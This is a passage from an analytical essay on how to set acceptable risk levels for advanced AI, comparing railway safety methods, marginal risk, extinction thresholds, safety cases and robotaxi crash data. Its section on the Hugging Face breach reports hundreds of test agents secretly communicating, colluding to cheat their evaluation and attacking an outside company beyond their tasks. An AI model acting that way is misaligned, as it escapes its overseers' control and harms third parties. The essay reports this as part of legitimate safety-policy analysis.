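The European Union's rule for AI models comes closest to using a reference system. The AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) lightens some of these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. Such a model needs no evaluation by independent outside experts, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The provider also need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report (*Overview of the Code of Practice*).

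To use the exemption, the provider compares the two models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and their other characteristics, such as architecture. The provider must not know of any difference that would foreseeably increase the risk. The comparison is much like the French engineer's list of differences between two metros. It also requires detailed knowledge of the reference model, which usually only the company that built it has, so most providers will compare a new model with one of their own.

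The exemption suits smaller or slightly modified versions of an existing model, because a higher score on the relevant benchmarks normally rules it out. A company that releases the most capable model in the world cannot use it, except perhaps when the improvement is very small. The code therefore reserves the exemption for models whose risks someone has already assessed, which seems right.

A model can qualify as the reference in two ways, one stricter than the other. The stricter way is to have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. A model that used the shortcut has not done this, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for the next one. That would prevent the long chains of equivalence that caused trouble with American hip implants. The other way is to have been on the market before the code appeared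 in July 2025. The provider must have no reasonable grounds to think such a model's risks are unacceptable, but the model need not have been assessed under the code. American device law treated products from before 1976 in much the same way, although the EU's older models will go out of use far sooner than a hip design.

### Could an AI model serve as a reference system under GAME?

A French metro can serve as a reference only after two years of service with a good record. AI models rarely lead for nearly that long. In 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported Epoch AI's finding that the lead on its index of model capabilities had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model led for about seven weeks, which is shorter than the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

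At this pace, about fifteen models would take the lead in the two years that a reference needs to qualify. In September 2026, a developer would have had to go back to about the time of o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, to find a leading model with two years' service. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, or 28 points over two years. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points. The record of a model that much weaker would be poor evidence about what people could do with its successor.

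A popular AI model may have more users in its first week than a metro has in years, so its developer will soon learn about common problems such as bad medical advice. Rare or slow harms can take longer to appear. Someone who used a model to develop a weapon might need many months, so the lack of an attack in the first seven weeks would be almost no evidence that the model is safe.

STRMTG also disqualifies a reference if an accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. Several leading models would fail on that ground. One of OpenAI's unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, as Free Press Journal reported. A model from either company might still be safer than its rivals, but neither company's incidents amount to a good record by railway standards.

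The condition that the two systems do similar things in similar surroundings is even harder to meet. A metro keeps running in the same tunnels, but a model that people used mainly for conversation last year may control a browser or run a company's software this year.

It is also unclear who accepted the baseline. An old metro line has at least been through an approval procedure, and an inspector who considers it unsafe can refuse it as a reference. Search engines and a competitor's chatbot are in the baseline because they exist, and nobody approved the level of risk they created. People have lived with the internet of 2021 long enough that we can reasonably say they tolerate its risks, even if they never consented to them. It is much less plausible to say this of a model that a rival released last month, over the objections of the company that now wants to use it as a baseline.

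### What many small additions add up to

Successive comparisons between AI models can drift, as they can between railway systems. If each new leading model increased the expected harm from some kind of misuse by 5 per cent, as in the signalling example, no single release would look significant, but after 17 new leading models the expected harm would be 2.3 times its starting level.

Railways eventually scrap their old equipment, but a developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights once it has published them, so an open model remains part of what people can already do. Open models trail the leading models by only about four months, so a capability that is new and alarming in January may be part of the public baseline by May. A company could then eliminate most of its model's marginal risk by delaying release.

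Marginal risk can also miss harm when companies release models at about the same time. Suppose two companies have each built a model that would raise yearly losses from cyberattacks from 100 million euros to 130 million, and attackers need only one of them. Each company can truthfully say that its release adds nothing to these losses if the other company releases too. If both release for that reason, losses rise by 30 million euros, but neither company's marginal risk includes any of the increase.

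Supporters of marginal risk have several replies, the simplest of which is to freeze the baseline. OpenAI has done this for biological and chemical weapons by comparing each model with the tools of 2021, however many chatbots have appeared since. Small additions to risk then accumulate until they cross the threshold. But when OpenAI's advisers judge whether the safeguards on a model rated High are sufficient, they also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. This second baseline moves with every release, so a model can count as highly dangerous compared with 2021 and still need less protection because a rival's model is equally dangerous.

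Freezing the baseline also has drawbacks. By 2030, comparing each new model with the tools of 2021 might attribute to it a danger that anyone could already find in dozens of older models, which is the mistake that measuring marginal risk was supposed to correct. A frozen baseline would also work increasingly like an absolute criterion, as MEM's 1999 limit now does.

Another reply is that harm need not rise with capability. Kapoor and colleagues count improvements in defence in their fifth step, and a model that helps attackers find flaws also helps software companies repair them. If defenders repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, total harm may fall even though each model, taken alone, makes attackers more capable. This is quite plausible for software, which companies can update within days, but less so for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes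 far longer. Either way, one has to measure total harm, which a series of comparisons with last month's model would not reveal.

Anthropic's practice of reporting overall and marginal risk together deals with this more directly. A reader can see both that a model adds little risk and that overall risk is rising. The report does not by itself oblige anyone to act on that rise.

A company can fairly answer that it controls only the risk it adds. If it holds back a model that adds little, it gives up revenue and influence while the total risk barely changes. That is a good reason to judge a company's conduct partly by marginal risk, but a much weaker reason for a government to accept the total, because a government can restrict all the companies at once. MEM includes a rough rule for dividing a total, which gives each of twenty systems a twentieth of the risk they may add together. No developer's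 framework starts from a total for the whole industry, and a government that wanted to divide one up would first have to say how much risk from AI is acceptable altogether.

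## The case for absolute limits where AI replaces nothing

A government could base part of such a total on comparison, but only for harms that existed before AI. Some harms come with a task that AI takes over from people, such as driving. Human drivers have an accident record, and their accidents stop when the machine takes over, so "at least as safe" has a clear meaning. AI makes other existing harms easier to cause, such as fraud and computer intrusion, and one can try to measure how much a model adds to them (its marginal risk). The remaining harms have no earlier counterpart. The main example is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or switch off a capable AI system that acts against their interests. Nobody has an accident rate for this, because no earlier machine was capable enough to cause it.

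One system can cause harms from more than one of these groups. A driverless car replaces a human driver, but if a faulty update reaches a million cars overnight, they may all make the same mistake the next morning, which human drivers never do.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar division. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented ones. The two divisions match only roughly, since OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity although computer intrusion is an old crime.

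### Where the Hugging Face breach belongs

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case for distinguishing old harms from new ones. OpenAI was testing how well its agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) could exploit flaws in software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

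People have broken into companies' computers for decades, so anyone assessing the damage could compare it with the damage from other break-ins and conclude that AI had made an existing crime easier.

The attack's origin was unusual. Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their tasks. The Decoder reported that they were trying to steal the test solutions, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Neither motive resembles that of an ordinary criminal. The scale was also unusual, with hundreds of agents working on a joint project within three days of the first message. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

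Software had escaped its maker's control before. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet much faster than he had intended. By a common estimate, it disabled about 6,000 computers. But every copy followed instructions Morris had written, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out their own plan and divided the work among themselves.

A sceptic could still call the breach ordinary negligence, because many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and they communicated through a software store that nobody had designed to keep its users apart. Better isolation might well have prevented the attack. But how much isolation is enough depends on what the agents can do, which OpenAI had misjudged.

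It seems best to assess the loss of control over several hundred agents separately from the damage the breach caused. A regulator can compare the damage with that of human intrusions, and would probably find it unremarkable, but that comparison would leave out the loss of control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence, although the damage was far from catastrophic.

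The breach also shows how a harm without a counterpart can acquire one. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. In a few years there may be enough incidents to calculate a rate, and a developer could then argue that its new model escapes no more often than the last one. GAME excludes reference systems with known safety defects, but a looser comparative rule could allow a record of failures to become the accepted baseline.

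### What a comparison with nothing gives

If GAME's baseline is zero, only a system with no risk can pass. No engineer can prove that a system has no risk, so the rule forbids every system that might conceivably escape control. One could also read the rule as inapplicable because there is nothing to compare the system with, in which case it sets no limit.

The best argument for absolute limits is that, where AI replaces nothing, a comparative rule gives a result that doesn't depend on the size of the risk. Depending on how one reads it, the rule would support either a complete ban or complete freedom, whether the chance of disaster is one in ten or one in ten billion.

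Marginal risk does not help either, because if nothing of the kind existed before, the risk a model adds is the whole risk.

Some people would accept zero tolerance for particular activities. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI thinks nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI without human direction, "unless and until it can be done safely". This condition would amount to a permanent ban if "safely" meant without any risk, so it must allow some risk, and someone has to decide how much.

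Some unprecedented technologies can be compared with a natural reference system. Around 2000, some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, near New York, might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Nothing comparable exists for AI systems that can plan, write software and copy themselves. Evolution did produce one species more capable than the rest, but what humans have done to other animals is not reassuring.

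### The French fallback

Article R. 3152-2 of the French transport code, which applies GAME to automated road transport, allows a specific safety study to establish the level of safety when no comparable system exists for assessing a system or one of its parts. Someone must first show that no comparable system exists, and the study must follow accepted professional practice.

STRMTG considers such a study to be the explicit risk analysis that driverless shuttles already need for many hazards. Engineers list the system's functions and its safe states, in which it poses no danger, such as being parked at the roadside. They look for hazards by working back from each possible accident to its causes and forward from each possible failure to its effects. If they have to set a safety objective themselves, it may be numerical or qualitative, and they add a margin because the technology is new.

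So a comparative law need not end in either a ban or complete freedom. The fallback helps less with loss of control, however, because it still depends on the accident records of other kinds of transport. A driverless shuttle may be a new machine, but vehicle collisions have long killed people, and engineers know how often. The fallback can be used when there is no reference system, but it still requires knowledge of the harm itself.

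The other requirements are also harder to meet. Engineers have rules of the art for analysing a brake failure, but hardly any yet for analysing whether a model would evade its operators. A safe state may not exist either, because switching off a model is safe only if no copy is running elsewhere.

### Safety cases and thresholds

The nearest equivalent for AI to the French safety study is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for achieving goals. Ideally, this documentation would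 amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. French transport law requires an independent body to assess the safety study, while OpenAI makes these decisions itself, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

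A safety case still requires a limit. It concludes that a system is "acceptably" safe, and a reader can check that only if they know what level of risk counts as acceptable. Two safety cases could contain identical evidence and reach opposite conclusions because one author would tolerate a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and the other only one in a million.

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a harm of a given severity, from capability thresholds, which set the capabilities at which a model needs stronger safeguards. For example, a risk threshold might limit the probability that a model causes a thousand deaths to one in 10,000 a year, while a capability threshold might apply once a model can copy itself to other computers without help.

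They recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to work out capability thresholds, and base most decisions on the capability thresholds, because estimates of risk from AI are still unreliable. If the estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly. They also think regulators are better placed than companies to decide how much risk society should bear. Under this arrangement, a risk threshold is useful even though no one can measure a model against it. The weak point is setting capability thresholds from a tolerable level of risk, since that requires much the same estimate that was too unreliable to use directly.

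In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. *People must remain in control of the future*, which its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman co-wrote, sets out the proposal. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and would let the limits change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow.

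This is a capability threshold, but an unusual one because it is set relative to what people can understand and do. The aim is to prevent AI from getting too far ahead of that baseline, not to match it. The proposal is attractive because it addresses loss of control directly, and even a system with good intentions could be hard to supervise if nobody understood its work. But it doesn't give a numerical limit for how far ahead AI may get.

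OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) lists several difficulties. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because these come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. An absolute limit should have a unit of measurement settled in advance, which this proposal does not yet have.

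### Applying MEM to everyone alive

MEM looks like a good substitute because it doesn't need an earlier system for comparison. Nuclear regulation provides a precedent for limiting a new risk to a fraction of an existing one, though it used a much smaller fraction than MEM does. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced. About five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, so the goal allowed roughly one additional death per 2 million people a year.

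If a system exposed all 8 billion people alive, MEM's limit of one in 100,000 a year would allow 80,000 expected deaths a year. Replacing the railway standard's baseline with the worldwide death rate of children would triple the limit and allow 240,000. An AI system that killed 80,000 people every year would be a scandal, and no regulator would keep it in service merely because each person's risk was small.

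More seriously, MEM cannot distinguish this system from a far more dangerous one. Suppose one AI system causes separate accidents that give each person a one in 100,000 chance of being killed each year. Another system harms no one in an ordinary year, but each year it has a one in 100,000 chance of killing everybody.

| | Separate accidents | One chance of killing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each person | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
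| Expected deaths a year | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | About 80,000 | None |
| Deaths over a century | About 8 million, almost certainly | None, or 8 billion with a chance of 1 in 1,000 |

Individual risk is the same in both columns because it depends only on how likely each person is to die, not on whether people die together. The expected number of deaths is also the same, since it is the sum of the individual risks. The columns differ in the spread of deaths. In the first, the number of deaths varies by a few hundred from year to year, while in the second, either no one dies or everyone does.

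Someone who cares only about their own chance of survival might be indifferent between the separate accidents and the single disaster. But after the separate accidents, survivors can sue the developer, repair the system or switch it off. The single disaster leaves nobody to learn from it, and nobody will be born later. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing all of it is much greater than that between losing nobody and losing 99 per cent, mainly because extinction would also end everything that future generations might achieve. Measures of individual risk and expected deaths cannot capture this difference.

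MEM's allowance for several technologies makes the problem worse. If twenty systems each had a one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the combined chance would be one in 5,000 a year, or about 2 per cent over a century.

The railway standard has a stricter rule for large accidents, called differential risk aversion. Under this rule, the AI system with separate accidents could stay at one in 100,000, while the one that might kill everybody would have to meet a much lower limit.

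How much lower depends on how steeply the limit falls as deaths increase, and the railway standard was written with train crashes in mind. Suppose the basic limit applied to accidents with up to 100 deaths, and the tolerable risk then fell in proportion to the number of people killed. For 8 billion deaths, it would be one in 8 trillion a year. If it fell only with the square root of that number, like the weights that Swiss railway engineers use, it would be about one in 900 million. Both versions penalise large accidents heavily, but the first is almost 9,000 times stricter. The choice between twenty systems and fifty, which matters a little on a railway, is trivial by comparison. The limit for extinction risk therefore depends almost entirely on how averse one is to catastrophes.

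### The natural extinction rate as a baseline

One could also apply MEM's reasoning to humanity as a whole instead of to one person, and compare the extinction risk from a system with the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) bases its estimate on the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of extinction is *p* and stays constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *p*)^*T*. At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. For the genus *Homo*, which has existed for about 2 million years, the same reasoning gives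 a likely upper limit of one in 870,000 a year.

Every living species will find that it has survived so far, which could bias estimates of its extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concluded that this bias was unlikely to change their limits much, and the limits also fit the extinction rates of other mammals. But Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warned that no similar guarantee exists for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological war, and advanced AI is clearly another such risk.

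By this measure, MEM's limit for individuals is far too lenient as a limit on extinction. Its yearly chance of one in 100,000 is more than eight times the likely upper limit on the natural extinction rate. Applying MEM's fraction of one twentieth to that upper limit would allow a new technology to add a yearly extinction risk of at most one in 17.4 million.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a limit of about one in 100 million a year, nearly six times stricter. The strictest figure comes from the debate about the collider. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent objected to experts who were reassured by a chance of disaster below one in 50 million, because with 6 billion people alive, that still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He calculated that the yearly chance would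 have to be no more than about one in 10^15 to be consistent with how governments limit radiation risks, even without counting future generations.

| Yearly chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|
| MEM's individual limit: 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 |
| Likely upper limit on natural extinction: 1 in 870,000 | 9,200 |
| One twentieth of that: 1 in 17.4 million | 460 |
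| Russell's limit: 1 in 100 million | 80 |
| Kent's limit: 1 in 10^15 | 1 every 125,000 years |

The lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10 billion, so an "absolute" limit still depends on its author's reasoning. The natural rate has the advantage that the reason for choosing it is easy to understand. A risk well below that rate would hardly change humanity's prospects.

But the baseline also has weaknesses. The figure of one in 870,000 is only an upper limit on the natural rate. If the true rate were one in 100 million, an allowance of one in 17.4 million would raise humanity's total risk to almost seven times the natural rate, instead of adding 5 per cent. Living with volcanoes also doesn't mean that people have agreed to the risk, and a company, unlike a volcano, chooses to add to the danger.

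### Whether anyone can estimate such a risk

The main practical objection to all these limits is that nobody can tell whether a system meets them. The existing estimates are opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups' estimates hardly converged after months of debate.

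Which group was right does not matter much here, because even the superforecasters' figure, spread evenly over the remaining years of the century, is about one in 20,000 a year, roughly 5,000 times Russell's limit. The risk would be within the limit only if they had overestimated it by at least that factor. That is possible, because people are bad at judging tiny probabilities, but it is a poor reason for confidence.

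Showing that a system does meet the limit is much harder. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010), a paper on risk estimates for rare disasters, explains why. An argument that a disaster is extremely unlikely may contain a mistake. The real chance of disaster is therefore an average of the chance if the argument is sound and the chance if it is flawed, weighted by the probability of each case.

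Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of one in a billion, which is within Russell's limit. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its safety argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a risk of one in 10,000, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in 10,000, and few safety arguments in a field as young as AI can be trusted that much.

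If no evidence could ever show that a system meets an absolute limit, the limit is a ban in practice. This undermines the best argument for absolute limits, which is that they avoid the choice between a ban and complete freedom. A developer might reasonably prefer an explicit ban, because everyone can at least argue about it.

A supporter of limits can reply that people routinely use numbers they cannot verify directly. Nobody has run a signalling system for the billion hours that the European target implies. Engineers reach such targets by analysing the parts and adding redundancy, and they use the target to decide how much to add. The reply has some force, but it relies on components whose failures are well understood and mostly independent. METR's investigation found hundreds of agents coordinating with one another, so their failures cannot be treated as independent.

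In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance that they would lose control of a superintelligence. He named this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a leader of the project that built the first atomic bomb. According to a 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of the explosion destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the underlying physics, later insisted that such an explosion had been impossible. The physicists' safety argument rested on known laws of nature, and the number seems to have added little to it. An AI company has no such laws, so asking it for a number mainly shows how uncertain it is, which is still worth knowing before it builds the system.

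The proposal of Koessler and colleagues seems the most workable. A very low risk threshold can justify strict capability thresholds and demanding safeguards, but it would be misleading to approve a system because its estimated risk of causing extinction was one in 200 million.

### The deaths that AI might prevent

The other main objection is that the status quo can be unsafe even where AI has no predecessor. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases of old age, and a sufficiently capable AI might help cure these diseases. RAND made a similar argument about automated cars, but far more lives are at stake with AI.

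The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and he counts only the interests of people already alive. In his simplest calculation, people have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, average life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Developing it would then increase the average person's expected lifespan as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is slightly more than 40 years.

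The result depends almost entirely on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence doubled the remaining 40 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 50 per cent. If it added four years, the highest acceptable risk would be about 9 per cent. Even 9 per cent is far higher than any limit in the table, so a person who shares Bostrom's assumptions would find Russell's limit far too strict.

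The conflict is sharpest over delay. Suppose a developer could launch now with a one-off risk of one in 1,000 that everyone dies, or wait a year and remove the risk completely. Launching now means 8 million expected deaths. During a year's wait, 62 million people would die of other causes, and if superintelligence would have saved most of them, waiting leads to more deaths than launching. Russell's limit would still rule out the launch.

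Bostrom thinks delay is sometimes justified. About 0.8 per cent of the people now alive would die during a year's delay, so by the same arithmetic the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.8 percentage points, which early safety work might easily do. In his more detailed models, which include quality of life and the pace of safety research, the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

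Bostrom's calculation deliberately leaves out everyone who has not been born, to see what follows for existing people alone. Anyone who thinks the loss of all future generations matters would accept a much longer delay for a small reduction in risk. The comparison with surgery is also imperfect, because a patient can refuse the operation, while the 8 billion people exposed to superintelligence have no such choice. Many young and healthy people, who have the least to gain, would presumably prefer to wait, and MEM was originally meant to protect exactly this group.

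Medical progress could also continue without a risky superintelligence. More limited AI systems might find many of the same cures with less danger of losing control. Only the benefit superintelligence would add beyond those systems counts in its favor, so supporters of Bostrom's argument have to estimate that marginal benefit as carefully as opponents estimate the marginal risk.

AI might also reduce other dangers to humanity, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Suppose these pose a yearly extinction risk of one in 10,000, and an AI system would halve it while adding a risk of one in 100,000. The system would lower the total risk by 40 per cent, but its own risk would exceed every limit in the table except MEM's. A regulator who enforced any of those limits would leave humanity in greater danger, much as MEM could keep human drivers on the road when safer machines were available.

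STRMTG avoids such calculations for driverless shuttles by refusing to count the car journeys they replace. That exclusion would be harder to justify for AI if the benefits were anywhere near as large as Bostrom supposes. But allowing developers to offset a risk of extinction with cures nobody has yet found would let the most optimistic company decide how much danger everyone else must accept. A regulator could reasonably demand evidence of the benefits at least as good as the evidence of the risks. It could then give some weight to a new drug that an AI system has already helped to develop, but none to a hypothetical life expectancy of 1,400 years.

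## Can "at least as safe" be shown before deployment?

A regulator who demands evidence of safety has to know how much can be gathered before a system goes into service. Among people who agree that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as human drivers, some want manufacturers to prove this before deployment. Others argue that only years of driving could provide the proof, so the requirement would keep the vehicles off the road permanently. For fatal accidents, the arithmetic supports the view that proof can only come after deployment, but this does not mean regulators should approve a vehicle without any evidence.

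### How far a fleet has to drive

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate of fatal accidents is below a target, a fleet must drive a distance equal to three divided by the target rate without a fatal accident. For the French target of 1.26 fatal accidents per billion kilometres on ordinary roads, that is about 2.4 billion kilometres. A fleet with a rate exactly at the target would have three fatal accidents on average over that distance, and the chance of it having none is only about 5 per cent (e^−3).

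The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016). Using the death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles, they found that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

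RAND's distance is 443 million kilometres, less than a fifth of the French one, which would take the same hundred cars 68 years to cover. Almost all of the difference in distance arises because STRMTG set its target at a fifth of the human rate, while Kalra and Paddock asked only whether the cars matched the average driver. The human rates themselves are close, at 6.3 fatal accidents per billion kilometres in France and 6.8 deaths in the United States.

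Both distances are minimums, because any fatal accident during the test would lengthen them. One would raise the French distance to 3.8 billion kilometres, and two would raise it to 5 billion. Even a service whose true rate was half the target would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one fatal accident in 2.4 billion kilometres. It would need a test of about 15 billion kilometres to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

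Measuring the death rate takes even longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the American road death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before anyone could estimate that rate to within 20 per cent. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in advance, and that regulators needed rules that could change as the technology did.

Less serious crashes are more frequent, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and three divided by that rate is about 4 million miles. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), the robotaxi company Waymo judged that 6.1 million miles with safety drivers on board were enough to detect moderate or large differences in the frequency of minor collisions.

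### The robotaxi record so far

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records for human-driven passenger vehicles on similar streets in the same areas, and counts every crash regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
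|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The intervals follow from the crash counts if we treat the human rate as exact. The last row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had already applied this method to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, which divided crashes into eleven types. In the 2026 data, the improvement varies greatly between types. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The reduction was proportionally much smaller for front-to-rear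 crashes, with 88 compared with 169.

In most of those 88 crashes, another driver probably ran into the robotaxi. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined federal crash reports from all American operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles hit the car in front 0.12 times as often as another car hit them (95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.23), while for human drivers the ratio is 1. If the 0.12 ratio applies to Waymo's 88 crashes, other vehicles struck the robotaxi in about 79 of them, compared with about 85 for human drivers over the same distance. Other drivers would then run into a Waymo about as often as they run into anyone else, and nearly all the improvement would come from Waymos hitting fewer cars.

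A review of individual crashes supports the same conclusion. When Waymo had driven 96 million miles, the newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of its most serious recent crashes. The crash most clearly Waymo's fault was due to a mechanical failure, in which a wheel came off.

The main independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The institute analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 Waymo crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. With a count of 64, the uncertainty interval for that reduction is roughly 59 to 75 per cent.

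Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

Insurance claims are another useful measure because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, and both differences were statistically significant.

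All these results concern one company. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared early driverless services in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, but its rival Cruise had a significantly higher one. Waymo's record therefore does not justify approving another company's car.

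Nobody can yet make the comparison for fatal crashes alone. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles, and it groups deaths with serious injuries. At the American average, one would expect about three deaths in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo has almost reached RAND's distance, at which only a record without a single death would be conclusive. Even that record would not show that Waymo meets the French target, because it would rule out only rates above 6.9 fatal accidents per billion kilometres, more than five times what the target allows.

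It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths, because speeding and drunk driving cause many fatal crashes and Waymo designs its cars to avoid both. But this assumes that deaths fall along with injuries. Jang found that robotaxis have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, with far fewer single-vehicle crashes and far fewer collisions while turning across oncoming traffic, so the usual ratio of injuries to deaths may not apply.

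### What could bias the comparison

Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, while robotaxi companies have to report even minor ones. According to the estimates Waymo uses, the police never hear of 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property, or of 32 per cent of those that injure someone. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent rather than 82 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, where the remaining bias probably favours human drivers.

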